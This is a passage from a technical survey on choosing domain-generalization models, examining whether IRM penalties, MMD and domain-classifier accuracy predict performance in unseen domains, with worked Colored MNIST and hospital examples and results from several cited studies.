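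Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) address the size of the network instead. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, they argue that large networks are easier to train, but that the extra parameters damage IRM's ability to generalize much more easily than ERM's. They therefore prune the network to reduce its capacity to fit the training data. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) analyze theoretically how well a limit on the number of features selects invariant ones from a finite sample. For a developer choosing among finished models, this work suggests that a low penalty is more informative when the network is too small to memorize its data.

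### Extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) changes the penalty in a different way, starting from an idea behind V-REx. The average loss over a mixture of domains is the weighted average of the domains' losses. Allowing negative weights gives the loss in an imaginary domain that differs from the training domains more than they differ from each other. The IRM penalty does not combine in this way, because it squares an average. The new penalty therefore squares each example's slope before averaging. One variant then gives extra weight to the domain with the highest average, and the other adds the variance of the averages across domains.

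The new value is never smaller than the IRM penalty, and slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel in it. On Colored MNIST it is 0.23 in both domains for the best-fitting shape model, and 0.49 and 0.28 for the best-fitting colour model, so it ranks the two correctly. But it penalizes the shape model for unavoidable label noise, and it is still almost zero for a network that has memorized every label. Like the Bayesian penalty, it is a better candidate for training than for judging an overfitted network on its own training data.

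The paper also plots penalty against test performance for the last 50 epochs of training a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. Plain IRM's penalty on the training domains had fallen to nearly zero, but its test results were worse than those of the two extrapolated variants, which had higher penalties. For Bayesian IRM and BLO, another variant of IRM, the versions with and without extrapolation reached similar penalties but clearly different test results. A developer choosing between these networks by penalty would have picked the worse one in the first case and had no basis for choosing in the second.

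The plots come from one dataset, and neighbouring epochs of the same run are not independent evidence. The average accuracies over three runs support the main point, with 64.7% for plain IRM and 68.1% and 66.8% for the extrapolated variants. The networks were chosen by oracle selection, so these figures compare the best networks from each method.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) had already compared how well the confidence of IRM variants matches their accuracy, because accuracy alone left it unclear how invariant their features were. The extrapolation paper uses two calibration measures. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, and an adapted version forms the groups differently. The averages on Colored MNIST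 are practically equal, although the paper describes plain IRM as worse on both measures in the plots. Expected calibration error was 10.4% for plain IRM and 10.5% for each extrapolated variant. The adapted error was 14.0% for plain IRM and 14.0% and 13.8% for the extrapolated variants.

Network size had little effect on plain IRM here. Its accuracy was 65.7% with a network of 0.3 million parameters and 64.7% with the ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million. Lin and colleagues had found that accuracy fell much more steeply with larger networks, but they used a fifth of the data. Oracle selection may also have hidden some of this effect, since it can favour a network from before memorization set in.

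## Features that hide the domain and still fail: colour alone, and unequal class proportions

Unlike the IRM penalty, MMD and domain-classifier accuracy do not depend on which label goes with a feature value. If a spurious feature is equally common in every domain, its MMD is zero even when its relation to the label changes between domains.

In Colored MNIST, colour does not reveal the domain, yet a model that relies on it fails in new domains. The two labels are about equally common, and colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first domain and 90% in the second. The share of red images is therefore $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$ in the first domain and $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$ in the second. A model that keeps only colour has the same feature distribution in both, so its MMD is zero with any kernel and no domain classifier can beat 50% accuracy. The same is true of a model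 that keeps only shape.

If the features keep both cues, a domain classifier can do slightly better than chance, because shape and colour agree in 65% of images in the first domain and 70% in the second. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the best possible accuracy is 52.5%.

| Features kept | Best domain classifier, all images (%) | Best domain classifier within each class (%) | Accuracy in training domains (%) | Accuracy in test domain (%) |
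|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour only | 50 | 55 | 85 | 10 |
| Shape and colour | 52.5 | 55 | 85 | 10 |
| None (constant) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Shape, colour and a constant all have zero discrepancy, so a developer who looks for the lowest discrepancy cannot choose between them. Breaking the tie by training-domain accuracy selects colour, which is the worst of the three. MMD otherwise needs correcting for the scale of the features, but the correction makes no difference here because zero stays zero at every scale.

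### Comparing domains class by class

The table's third column comes from a domain classifier that sees images of one class at a time. Among images labelled 1, colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one domain and 90% in the other, so the best classifier reaches 55% accuracy. Shape matches the label in 75% of cases in both domains, so the classifier stays at chance. The developer can rule out colour, then use accuracy to tell shape from the constant.

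This comparison needs labels and enough images of each class in both domains. The developer has labels for the training domains but must estimate them for an unlabelled test domain. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do part of this. If the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, the developer can calculate the class proportions in the unlabelled domain from a classifier's known error rates and its predictions there. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of each class and calls 82% of the unlabelled images positive. Then 90% of the unlabelled images must be positive, since $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The developer can reweight the labelled images to those proportions before comparing the features.

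Matching the features of each class across domains also limits the error. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the errors in the two domains then sum to at most twice the error on the worst class in the labelled domain. But the match has to hold for the test domain, and a match between training domains does not ensure this. If colour had matched the label in 85% of images in both training domains, the class-by-class comparison would also have missed the reliance on colour.

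Requiring features to have the same distribution across domains within each class can also rule out invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classification problem with noisy labels in which only the input distribution changes between domains. The raw input gives an invariant prediction rule there, but this requirement would exclude it.

Suppose 20% of patients in one hospital and 60% in another have a certain symptom. In both hospitals, 90% of patients with the symptom are ill, as are 10% of those without it, so the symptom is invariant in the IRM sense. But among ill patients, 69% have the symptom in the first hospital and 93% in the second, so a domain classifier can use it to identify a patient's hospital with up to 62% accuracy. Among all patients, the best accuracy is 70%, so that comparison also counts against the symptom.

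Uneven labelling causes the same problem here as it did for the IRM penalty. In the earlier example of a genuine sign of disease and a scanner's mark, the best domain classifier within each class reaches 60% accuracy using the sign and 51% using the mark.

### Class proportions of 50% and 90%

Colored MNIST has equal class proportions in every domain, but real domains often do not. Suppose half the patients in one hospital are ill, and 90% in another. A model whose features copy the true label makes no mistakes in either. A domain classifier trained on those features would assign every ill patient to the second hospital and every healthy one to the first. This is correct for 50% of the first hospital's patients and 90% of the second's, so its average accuracy is 70%. If the features were the same for every patient, its accuracy would be 50%. Selecting for low domain-classifier accuracy therefore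 rejects the perfect model in favour of one that can only give every patient the same diagnosis.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved for two classes, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, that the conflict affects every accurate model. Let $d$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The proof has four steps.

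1. A model computes its predictions from its features. The distributions of predictions in domains $S$ and $T$ are therefore no further apart than the distributions of features, $d(Z_S,Z_T)$.
2. In a domain where the model has error $\varepsilon$, the distribution of its predictions lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the distribution of true labels.
3. The distance between the label distributions is at most the sum of the distances along the way from the labels in $S$ to the predictions in $S$, then the predictions in $T$, then the labels in $T$. So $d(Y_S,Y_T)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+d(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$.
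4. If the labels differ more than the features do, rearranging and squaring gives

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

For class proportions of 50% and 90%, $d(Y_S,Y_T)$ is 0.383, so if the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the two errors sum to at least 0.073. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the bound to any number of classes.

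Simple counting gives a stronger result in this example. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the model labels the same share of patients ill in each. The true shares are 50% and 90%, so the gaps between predicted and true shares add up to at least 40 percentage points. The error rate in each hospital is at least as large as the gap there, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.40. More generally, they sum to at least 0.40 minus the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. A model with 5% error in each hospital must therefore have features that differ enough between hospitals for the best domain classifier to reach at least 65% accuracy, or at least 70% if the model makes no errors.

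When both hospitals are training domains, the developer can remove this effect by drawing equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each before computing the discrepancy. The domain classifier's accuracy on the label-copying features then falls to 50%. Balancing doesn't help with colour in Colored MNIST, where the classes are already balanced.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues report a similar trade-off for domain generalization, where forcing several training domains to the same feature distribution also has a drawback. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes part of this drawback to lost information. Reducing the discrepancy leaves fewer possible classifiers, and the features may suit the source domain better than the target.

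### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

Equal class proportions do not make a low discrepancy safe. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one input, $x$. In the source domain $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 0, and the label is 1 if $x>-\tfrac12$. In the target domain it is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if $x<\tfrac32$. The rule "label 1 if $x$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$" is correct for every input in both domains.

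Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so any discrepancy between them is zero. But the upper half has label 1 in the source domain and label 0 in the target domain, and the lower half has the opposite labels. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's source and target errors always sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target example.

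In the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, the extractor raises $\lambda^*$, the lowest combined error of any single classifier, from 0 to 1 while lowering the distance between domains to 0. Zhao and colleagues replaced $\lambda^*$ in their upper bound with a term that measures how much the labelling of the same feature value differs between domains. On the aligned features this term is 1, its maximum, and a developer cannot compute it without target labels. Their lower bound can be loose, as they acknowledge. Here it is 0 because each class makes up half of each domain, but the errors sum to 1.

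If both domains were training domains, the developer would notice the reversal, because no classifier on these features would beat 50% on the two together. The developer could miss a reversal in a test domain without labels, and measuring the MMD to that domain would not help, because it would be zero.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) on three sets of digit images with different class proportions. A DANN learns features meant to prevent a domain classifier, trained alongside it, from telling the domains apart. In four transfer tasks, accuracy on the target digits rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source digits kept rising. This fits the theory, but other effects of long training could also cause such a decline.

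### How Galstyan and colleagues divided the errors

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, asked which part of a model is responsible when it fails in a new domain. They kept the trained feature extractor fixed and measured four errors:

- the model's error in the training domains;
- the error in the unseen domains after fitting a new final layer to those domains alone;
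- the error in the unseen domains after fitting one final layer to the training and unseen domains together;
- the error of the original model in the unseen domains.

Suppose these four errors are 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. Of the 30%, 2 points arise because the model fits the training data imperfectly, 8 because the features separate the classes less well in the new domains, 5 because no single final layer suits all domains, and 15 because training did not find the best shared layer. Computing this split requires labels from unseen domains, so it can help diagnose a failure but cannot be used to select a model.

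They measured invariance with domain classifiers of the same kind as the model's final layer, which was linear. One version covered only the training domains, another added the unseen domains, and a third worked class by class. They proved that a model with no errors in the training domains also makes none in the test domains if its features have the same distribution within each class across training and test domains. Their proofs and experiments assume equal class proportions in all domains.

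One dataset was a variant of Colored MNIST with five domains, in which each digit had a different colour in each domain. All the algorithms, including ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable, yet the error in the unseen domain was usually above 80%. A domain classifier limited to the training domains would have given all these models the same good score. The score that included the unseen domain was more informative, and its correlation with the error was 0.4 to 0.5.

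The exception, ERM+HSIC, is the study's best evidence for seeking invariance. It adds a penalty meant to make the features independent of the domain once the label is known. With a penalty weight near 1, its features hid the domain across all five domains, and its test error fell to 9%, the same as its training error. At larger weights, the features collapsed and the training error rose.

The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Domain-classifier scores that included the unseen hospital did not correlate with the error there. In the better models, most of the error arose because the features separated the classes poorly in the unseen hospital. The appendix to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* also reports three runs of DeepCORAL, another name for CORAL. In all three, the features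 became more invariant by the end of training, but the model did not generalize better.

Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on general photographs, froze its features and trained only the final layer on Camelyon17. A domain classifier could easily identify the hospital from these features.

| Model trained by ERM | Error in validation hospital (%) | Error in test hospital (%) |
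|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Final layer only, frozen features | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| Final layer only, frozen features, no weight decay | 9.7 | 7.0 |

Galstyan and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. The frozen network supports the claim that they are not necessary, since it left the hospitals distinguishable and made about a quarter as many errors. But it also had a different architecture and had been trained on many more images, so the comparison does not show that less invariance caused the improvement, and the paper calls the causal link unclear. The claim that invariance is not sufficient applies to invariance among the training domains alone and to comparisons that ignore the label. Their theorem shows that invariance within each class, across training and test domains, is sufficient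 for a model that makes no training errors.

Even choosing models by accuracy on a whole unseen domain had mixed results in this study. On Colored MNIST, the correlation between accuracy in the validation and test domains was 0.98 for ERM+HSIC but only 0.31 for DANN. On Camelyon17, there was practically no correlation.

### Domains with rare classes

Class proportions differ most when some classes are rare and which ones are rare varies from domain to domain. For this case, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, showed that the error in a new domain is at most the error in the training domains plus two terms. The first adds up, over the classes, the change in the class's share times the model's training-domain error on that class. The second measures how far the features of each class have moved. In the two-hospital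 example, label-copying features make both terms zero, although a domain classifier reaches 70% on them.

They also compared algorithms on five long-tailed image collections, which have a few common classes and many rare ones. The table shows average accuracies, which they took from a 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues. MMD, DANN and C-DANN add a domain discrepancy to the training loss, and C-DANN compares domains class by class. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features.

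| Collection | ERM | MMD | DANN | C-DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| OfficeHome | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 75.3 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 59.4 |

MMD, DANN and C-DANN all score below ERM on four of the five datasets, by as much as 6.6 points on Terra Incognita. The lower bound would lead us to expect this. However, C-DANN should suffer less than DANN from unequal class proportions, yet it is not clearly better, and CORAL beats ERM on three datasets even though it also ignores the labels. These results come from using a discrepancy in training, so they don't settle whether the discrepancy can rank finished models.

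Yeom and colleagues tested a class-by-class measure more directly on VLCS. Their alignment loss is low when an image's features lie near the average features of its own class in other domains and far from the averages of other classes. Constant features therefore score badly, at about 2.9 with four domains and five classes, compared with about 1.1 for perfectly aligned and well-separated classes. They left out one domain at a time and, every ten training steps, recorded the loss on that domain and the gap between its error and the average training-domain error. A higher loss went with a larger gap (correlation 0.69).

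Yeom and colleagues computed the loss on the omitted collection using its labels, which a developer would not have. A developer could compute the same loss on a held-out training domain, but the paper did not test whether this predicts the gap in a further domain. The tiny p-value it reports also overstates the evidence, because neighbouring steps of one run are far from independent.

### Why the developer should train a new domain classifier

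DANN and similar algorithms report the accuracy of their domain classifier, the adversary, throughout training. Accuracy at chance does not guarantee that the features carry no trace of the domain, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict, for example, the sentiment of tweets, with an adversary that tried to guess the author's race (using the tweet's dialect as a proxy), gender or age. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to guess the same attribute from the network's features. Chance accuracy was 50% in every case.

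| Task and attribute | Attacker without adversarial training (%) | Attacker after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0%, while the attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%. On tweets that neither had seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. Adversarial training had removed only some of the information, although the adversary's accuracy suggested that it had removed all of it.

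A classifier trained afterwards can find information that the adversary no longer detects, probably because the network and the adversary change together and the network only has to fool the adversary's current weights. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out simple overfitting, because attackers also scored 58% to 64% on held-out parts of the adversary's training data. Larger adversaries did not help on sentiment and race. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's score to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias from text classifiers, also reports that adversarial training was too unstable to use.

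A developer who compares candidates by domain-classifier accuracy should therefore train a new classifier on each candidate's frozen features and test it on held-out images. Using the adversary's logged accuracy instead would unfairly favour adversarially trained models over ERM models.

### Capacity and sample size

The result also depends on which classifiers the developer allows. Zhao and colleagues point out the two extremes for the distance in their theory. If each allowed classifier gives every example the same answer, the distance between any two domains is zero. If every possible classifier is allowed, the distance is the total variation distance.

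In Colored MNIST, shape and colour together hide the domain from some classifiers but not others. Suppose each is coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Both values are equally common in each domain, and only the rate at which shape and colour agree differs. Since neither average differs between domains, logistic regression trained to predict the domain from shape and colour sets both weights to zero and stays at 50% accuracy. A classifier that can use their product reaches 52.5%.

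A more powerful domain classifier isn't always better for choosing a model. Galstyan and colleagues gave theirs the same form as the model's final layer, because domain information can't affect the model's predictions if the final layer can't use it. A more powerful classifier would penalise the model for that information. Work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020 found that the complexity of the invariant features strongly influences error in the target domain, so two candidates with the same discrepancy may still differ in how well they transfer.

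Detecting small differences also requires many images. Near 50%, the accuracy measured on $n$ held-out images has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. An accuracy of 52.5% is two standard errors above chance with 1,600 images, and the 55% that colour gives class by class is two standard errors above chance with 400. For a rare class with 30 images, the standard error is 9 points, so a domain classifier for that class alone could detect only a very large difference.

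### Test domains outside the span of the training domains

A more accurate measurement still concerns only the domains that the developer has. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) worked out how far it can carry over to others. They considered all mixtures of the training domains, such as a hospital whose patients are 30% like those of hospital A and 70% like those of hospital B. If no two training domains are further apart than $\epsilon$, no two mixtures are either. For an unseen domain $U$, their bound is

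$$R_U\le\sum_i\pi_iR_i+\gamma+\epsilon+\text{labelling mismatch}.$$

$R_i$ is the error in training domain $i$, and the weights $\pi_i$ define the mixture closest to $U$. The distance from that mixture to $U$ is $\gamma$. The last term measures how differently $U$ and the mixture label the same feature value. A developer can estimate the training errors and $\epsilon$, but $\gamma$ and the labelling mismatch depend on the unseen domain.

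For Colored MNIST, every term can be worked out.

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the training domains | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| $\epsilon$, distance between the training domains | 0 | 0 |
| $\gamma$, distance to the test domain | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling mismatch | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bound | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Actual error in the test domain | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The bound is exact for both models, but the two terms a developer can estimate favour colour, and only the labelling mismatch counts against it. Here $\gamma$ is zero because red and green are also equally common in the test domain, so even unlabelled test images would not reveal the problem.

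When the labelling is the same everywhere and the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, both unknown terms are zero, and a low $\epsilon$ together with low training error guarantees a low error on the unseen domain. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that the variety of training domains matters as well as the amount of data, because variety makes a new domain more likely to lie near some mixture of them. Variety in the relation between feature and label matters too. Ten more domains in which colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of images would leave colour's marginal discrepancy at zero and its training error near 0.15, but colour would have a high error on even a single labelled domain in which it is usually wrong.

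## Twelve thousand standard classifiers: how well MMD and domain-classifier scores predict test accuracy

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks by ERM and measured how far each network's features in a held-out domain lay from its features in the training domains. A developer cannot measure this distance for an unseen domain, but if it predicted test accuracy well, it would be worth looking for a substitute that needs only the training domains.

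The study's MMD and domain-classifier scores compare the training data with unlabelled images from the test domain. A developer facing an unseen domain has no such images, and the study did not score distances among the training domains.

### Networks and measures

About 6,000 of the networks classify digits from RotatedMNIST, whose six domains contain handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. The rest are split evenly between PACS and VLCS. For each dataset and set of training domains, Vedantam and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of learning rate and batch size, plus dropout and weight decay for PACS and VLCS. They trained every network for 5,000 steps and kept the last checkpoint. They measured validation error on half of the data in the training domains. In the test domain, they computed the measures on half of the images and the test error on the other half.

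ERM does not reward a low discrepancy, so these networks test discrepancy as a criterion for finished models.

The study computes MMD in two ways. The Gaussian version sums kernels of seven fixed widths, from about 0.022 to 22, and does not normalize the features. This leaves it open to the rescaling problem, so a scale-corrected MMD might do better. The simpler version adds the squared distance between the two domains' average features to the squared difference between their covariance matrices.

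The researchers trained the domain classifier, a linear classifier on the network's features, to tell training images from test images, using equal numbers of each. They call its accuracy the $\mathcal H$-divergence, where $\mathcal H$ is the family of classifiers allowed. They also tried measures that don't use a distance between domains. One is the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class. Another is the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how much the outputs change when the input changes slightly.

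The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with test error, averaged over conditions, where a condition is one dataset with one choice of domains. The last two columns combine each measure with validation error.

| Measure | Needs test images? | Alone | With validation error, one rule for all conditions | With validation error, a separate rule per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | no | 0.712 | – | – |
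| Entropy on training data | no | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Entropy on test images | yes | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Jacobian norm | yes | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernels | yes | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Domain classifier | yes | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| MMD, means and covariances | yes | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Validation error predicts test error far better than either MMD or the domain classifier does. It explains 61% of the variance in test error, compared with 26% for Gaussian MMD and 12% for the domain classifier. No other measure that can be computed without test images predicts test error better.

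These correlations show the strength of a relation but not its direction, because Vedantam and colleagues multiplied each measure by $1$ or $-1$ to make its correlation with test error positive. They report that for one measure, the path norm (computed from the network's squared weights), the direction was the opposite of the usual one. A developer has to know the direction in advance, because choosing the model with the lowest MMD is harmful if low MMD goes with high error.

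The study also does not report the accuracy of the network that each measure would pick. The 100 settings per condition include learning rates that differ by a factor of up to 100 for the digits, so some networks probably trained badly. Such networks are easy to identify by their validation error, which may partly explain why validation error has a high correlation.

### Why entropy on test images did well

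Only the entropy of predictions on test images beat validation error when used alone, and its advantage came from RotatedMNIST, where its correlation was 0.853, against 0.744 for validation error. Validation error was the better predictor on the other two datasets, with a correlation of 0.625 against 0.557 on VLCS and 0.732 against 0.662 on PACS.

Vedantam and colleagues suggest a reason for the entropy's advantage. Networks they trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees do much better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. A network's validation error is the same for both test domains, but its predictions are more confident at 15 degrees. If this explanation is right, some of the entropy's advantage comes from distinguishing easy test domains from hard ones. That would help someone forecast a network's accuracy, but not a developer choosing between networks for one fixed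 domain.

The Jacobian norm also depends on the dataset. Its correlation was 0.83 on RotatedMNIST and about 0 on PACS and VLCS.

### Two domains that are easy to tell apart but share one good classifier

Vedantam and colleagues illustrate the weak result for the domain classifier with a drawing of points in a plane. Circles and triangles are the two classes, and colour marks the domain. One straight line separates the domains, and another separates the classes in both domains.

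For example, suppose a network has two features. The first is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other in every domain. The second is 0 for all training images and 5 for all test images. A domain classifier can use the second feature to tell training images from test images every time, so by this measure the domains are as far apart as possible. But the final layer can't learn to rely on the second feature from the training data, where it is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature makes no mistakes in either domain.

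In the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, the source error and $\lambda^*$ (the lowest combined error of any single classifier) are both 0 here, while the distance term is at its maximum of 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%, and the actual error is 0.

The trained networks resembled this drawing. Vedantam and colleagues computed every term of the bound, using the test labels to compute $\lambda^*$. Where the bound was far above the true error, the cause was a large distance between the domains, not a large $\lambda^*$. A single classifier on the networks' features could usually have classified both domains well, even though the features did not align the domains.

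A tight bound did not guarantee a good ranking either. On RotatedMNIST, one version of the bound came very close to the true error, yet its correlation with that error was 0.422. On VLCS, the same version had a correlation of 0.567. A bound that is always within 0.05 of the true error can still misorder networks whose errors differ by 0.02, while a bound that always lies 0.5 above the true error ranks every network correctly.

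### Several figures for the same divergence

The paper reports correlations from 0.027 to 0.509 for its divergences, depending on which terms of the bound are included. Besides the $\mathcal H$-divergence, it uses the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence from the later version of the theory. To estimate the latter, the researchers look for two classifiers that disagree as often as possible on the training images and agree as often as possible on the test images. They either pool the training domains or compare each one with the test domain and average the results.

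| Divergence | Alone | Plus validation error | Plus validation error and $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, training domains pooled | 0.038 | 0.152 | 0.509 |
| $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, one training domain at a time | 0.057 | 0.137 | 0.496 |
| $\mathcal H$ (domain classifier), training domains pooled | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.215 |

The first column comes from the appendix to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. All the high values are in the last column, which requires test labels because $\lambda^*$ depends on them. Without labels, the bound is nearly useless for ranking networks.

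The paper's main table also lists a correlation of 0.154 for an $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence "alone". According to the appendix, this figure is for the divergence plus validation error, and the divergence by itself reaches only 0.046. The domain classifier's 0.151 is for the divergence alone, but it is the best of six variants, because the researchers chose the measure from each family that correlated most with test error. In that variant, they scored the domain classifier on its own training examples. With held-out examples, which give a fairer measure of how distinguishable the domains are, the correlation was 0.105 with one training domain at a time and 0.049 with the domains pooled.

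Adding a divergence to validation error with equal weight, as the theorem does, lowers the correlation from 0.712 for validation error alone to at most 0.152 (middle column). The divergence evidently varies much more between networks than validation error does, and so dominates the sum.

Adding validation error to the domain-classifier score lowers its correlation with test error, and the same happens in all five variants for which the appendix gives both figures. Validation error is a good predictor of test error, so adding it should have strengthened the correlation if higher domain-classifier accuracy had gone with higher test error. The drop suggests instead that networks whose features made the domains easier to tell apart had slightly lower test error. If so, choosing the network with the lowest domain-classifier accuracy would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

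Measurement noise could also explain the weak correlations. Vedantam and colleagues checked for it on ten random networks each from VLCS and RotatedMNIST by recomputing each divergence on random resamples of the data. The average domain-classifier score was about 22 times its standard deviation, which they took as a sign that the measurement was reliable. But for a classifier with 95% accuracy, that ratio means a standard deviation of about 4 points, and differences between networks could easily be smaller than that.

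### Combining MMD with validation error

Discrepancy might still help as a supplement to validation error. To test this, Vedantam and colleagues predicted test error from

$$\alpha\cdot(\text{validation error})+\beta\cdot(\text{measure}),$$

fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 70% of the data and evaluating the prediction on the rest. They did this once with the same two weights for all datasets and domains, and once with separate weights for each condition.

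With the same weights in all conditions, adding Gaussian MMD lowers the correlation from 0.712 to 0.560. The extra information can lower the correlation because the fit minimizes the error over all conditions together, while the correlation measures the ranking within each one.

Suppose the networks in one condition have an average test error of 5% and an average MMD of 0.1, and those in another have 30% and 0.5, with the same average validation error in both. The fit can explain the 25-point gap in test error only through MMD, so it gives MMD a weight of about 0.6. Two networks in the same condition whose MMD differs by 0.1 for some irrelevant reason then have predicted errors about 6 points apart, which is more than enough to outweigh a real difference of one or two points in validation error. The digit networks and the ResNet-50s have different feature layers, so their MMD values could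 well differ between datasets by as much as in this example.

Adding the simpler MMD on means and covariances, the weakest measure in the first table when used alone, raises the correlation slightly, to 0.733. But the share of variance explained falls from 61% to 57%, so the evidence for an improvement is mixed. The result may differ from that for Gaussian MMD because this measure can take very large values. Doubling every feature multiplies its first term by 4 and its second by 16. A fit to data with such outliers would give the measure a tiny weight, leaving the combined rule close to validation error alone.

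With separate weights per condition, Gaussian MMD reaches 0.829 and explains 77% of the variance. No selection rule could use this result, because fitting the weights requires target-domain test errors for 70% of the networks, and a developer who had those errors could pick the network with the lowest error directly. The separate fits can also give MMD a positive weight in one condition and a negative weight in another, so a high correlation does not imply that a low MMD is good in every condition.

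Vedantam and colleagues write that a separate rule cannot do worse than validation error alone, since the fit can set the other weight to zero. This is true on the data used in the fit but not for the correlation they report, as the 0.705 for entropy on training data shows. But most of the gains are much too large for this to matter. MMD to the test domain does contain information about test error that validation error lacks, but it is hard to know which weight and sign to give it.

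The researchers fitted even the rule with common weights to test errors, which a developer would not have. They describe no experiment that fitted the weights on some domains and applied them to new ones. A developer with enough training domains could try this by holding out each in turn, but the drop to 0.560 shows that weights may not carry over between conditions.

The training method can also affect how well these measures predict test error. In the appendix, Vedantam and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,000 VLCS networks trained with CORAL. Most measures predicted test error about as well as before, but the results for both versions of MMD and for the Jacobian measures changed. Findings from ERM models may therefore not hold for CORAL models.

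Vedantam and colleagues write in their abstract that measures relating to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are "good predictors" of how well ERM models generalize. The correlation for MMD alone is at most 0.283, which does not support this claim. The claim fits only the combined rule with separate weights, which needs labels from the test domain. In the body of the paper, they say more cautiously that they aim to point towards new theory rather than provide a measure for practical use.

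*ERM++* (2023), a paper on improving ERM for domain generalization, cites the study for nearly the opposite conclusion. It mentions the low correlation between discrepancy and performance in arguing against training for domain-invariant features. The study did find a low correlation, but all the networks in the main study were ERM models, so the finding is not evidence about training with a discrepancy penalty.

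### Tuning with unlabelled images from the target domain

In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers train on labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain where they will use the model. They can therefore measure the discrepancy that Vedantam and colleagues measured, and some have used it to tune their models.

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, added the MMD between source and target features to the training loss as a penalty. They chose the penalty's weight on held-out labelled source images and unlabelled target images, looking for both a low source-classifier error and a high domain-classifier error. They justified this rule with a bound of the same form as Ben-David's.

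The rule needs both errors because the domain classifier's error alone would tend to select the largest weight on the list, as the IRM penalty does. On the two tasks for which Long and colleagues varied the weight from 0.1 to 2, target accuracy rose and then fell. The rule is plausible, but they do not say how they balanced the two errors, and they did not test the rule by comparing the weight it picked with the best one.

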